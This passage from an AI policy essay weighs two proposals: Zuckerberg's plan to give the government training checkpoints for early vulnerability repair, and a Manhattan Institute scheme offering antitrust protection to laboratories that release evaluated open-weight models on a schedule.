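Zuckerberg proposes that leading laboratories lend the government engineers and give it training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials could use the unfinished models to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems while training continued, instead of during a fixed review period, so the public wouldn't have to wait for the finished version.

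Repairs to the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found have been slow, so a few extra months for repairs could matter a great deal. But testing an early checkpoint is a poor substitute for testing the final model, because later training can add abilities the checkpoint lacked. That may be why officials asked for models close to launch. The laboratories could provide an early checkpoint so that repairs can start sooner, and then the final model for deciding whether to release it.

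Zuckerberg's plan is also hard to reconcile with his fear of concentrated power. The government would get strong models before anyone else, and he acknowledges that this might give it "some period of advantage". An agency that can use an early model to repair American systems could also use it to break into other people's. Each extra copy of the weights also gives spies another opportunity to steal them.

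The proposal would not bind a developer that found a serious danger late in training. Zuckerberg prefers close collaboration to a rigid process. Such collaboration would suit a developer on good terms with the administration better than one that had just fallen out with it.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting this protection to laboratories that commit in return to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

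American companies publish weights when it suits them, so start-ups can't plan around the next release. Regular releases would give start-ups an alternative to Chinese models, and competition among hosts would keep prices low. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. Each model has to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, and its release must not threaten the developer's intellectual property.

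The institute also worries about security. It cites a 2025 government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. The difference is a good reason for an ordinary business to prefer an American model. It matters less for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can remove the refusals from either kind of model.

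The bargain would give the review some force without a general licensing law, because a laboratory that broke its promises could lose its antitrust exemption. But a laboratory that didn't want the exemption could carry on as before, which limits the review's reach. Moonshot has no use for an American exemption, and a company that already publishes weights might see little reason to accept a compulsory evaluation in return for one. The exemption could even concentrate power if laboratories used their safety talks to coordinate prices or keep rivals out, so Congress would have to define narrowly what they could discuss.

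A developer normally wants its model to pass, but a company that would rather keep a profitable model closed might welcome a failure. It could exaggerate the danger or skimp on safeguards to make the model fail, then keep the weights and still claim the antitrust protection. The evaluator would therefore have to check the case against release as carefully as the case for it, and the agreement would need to require the company to release another model in place of one that failed.
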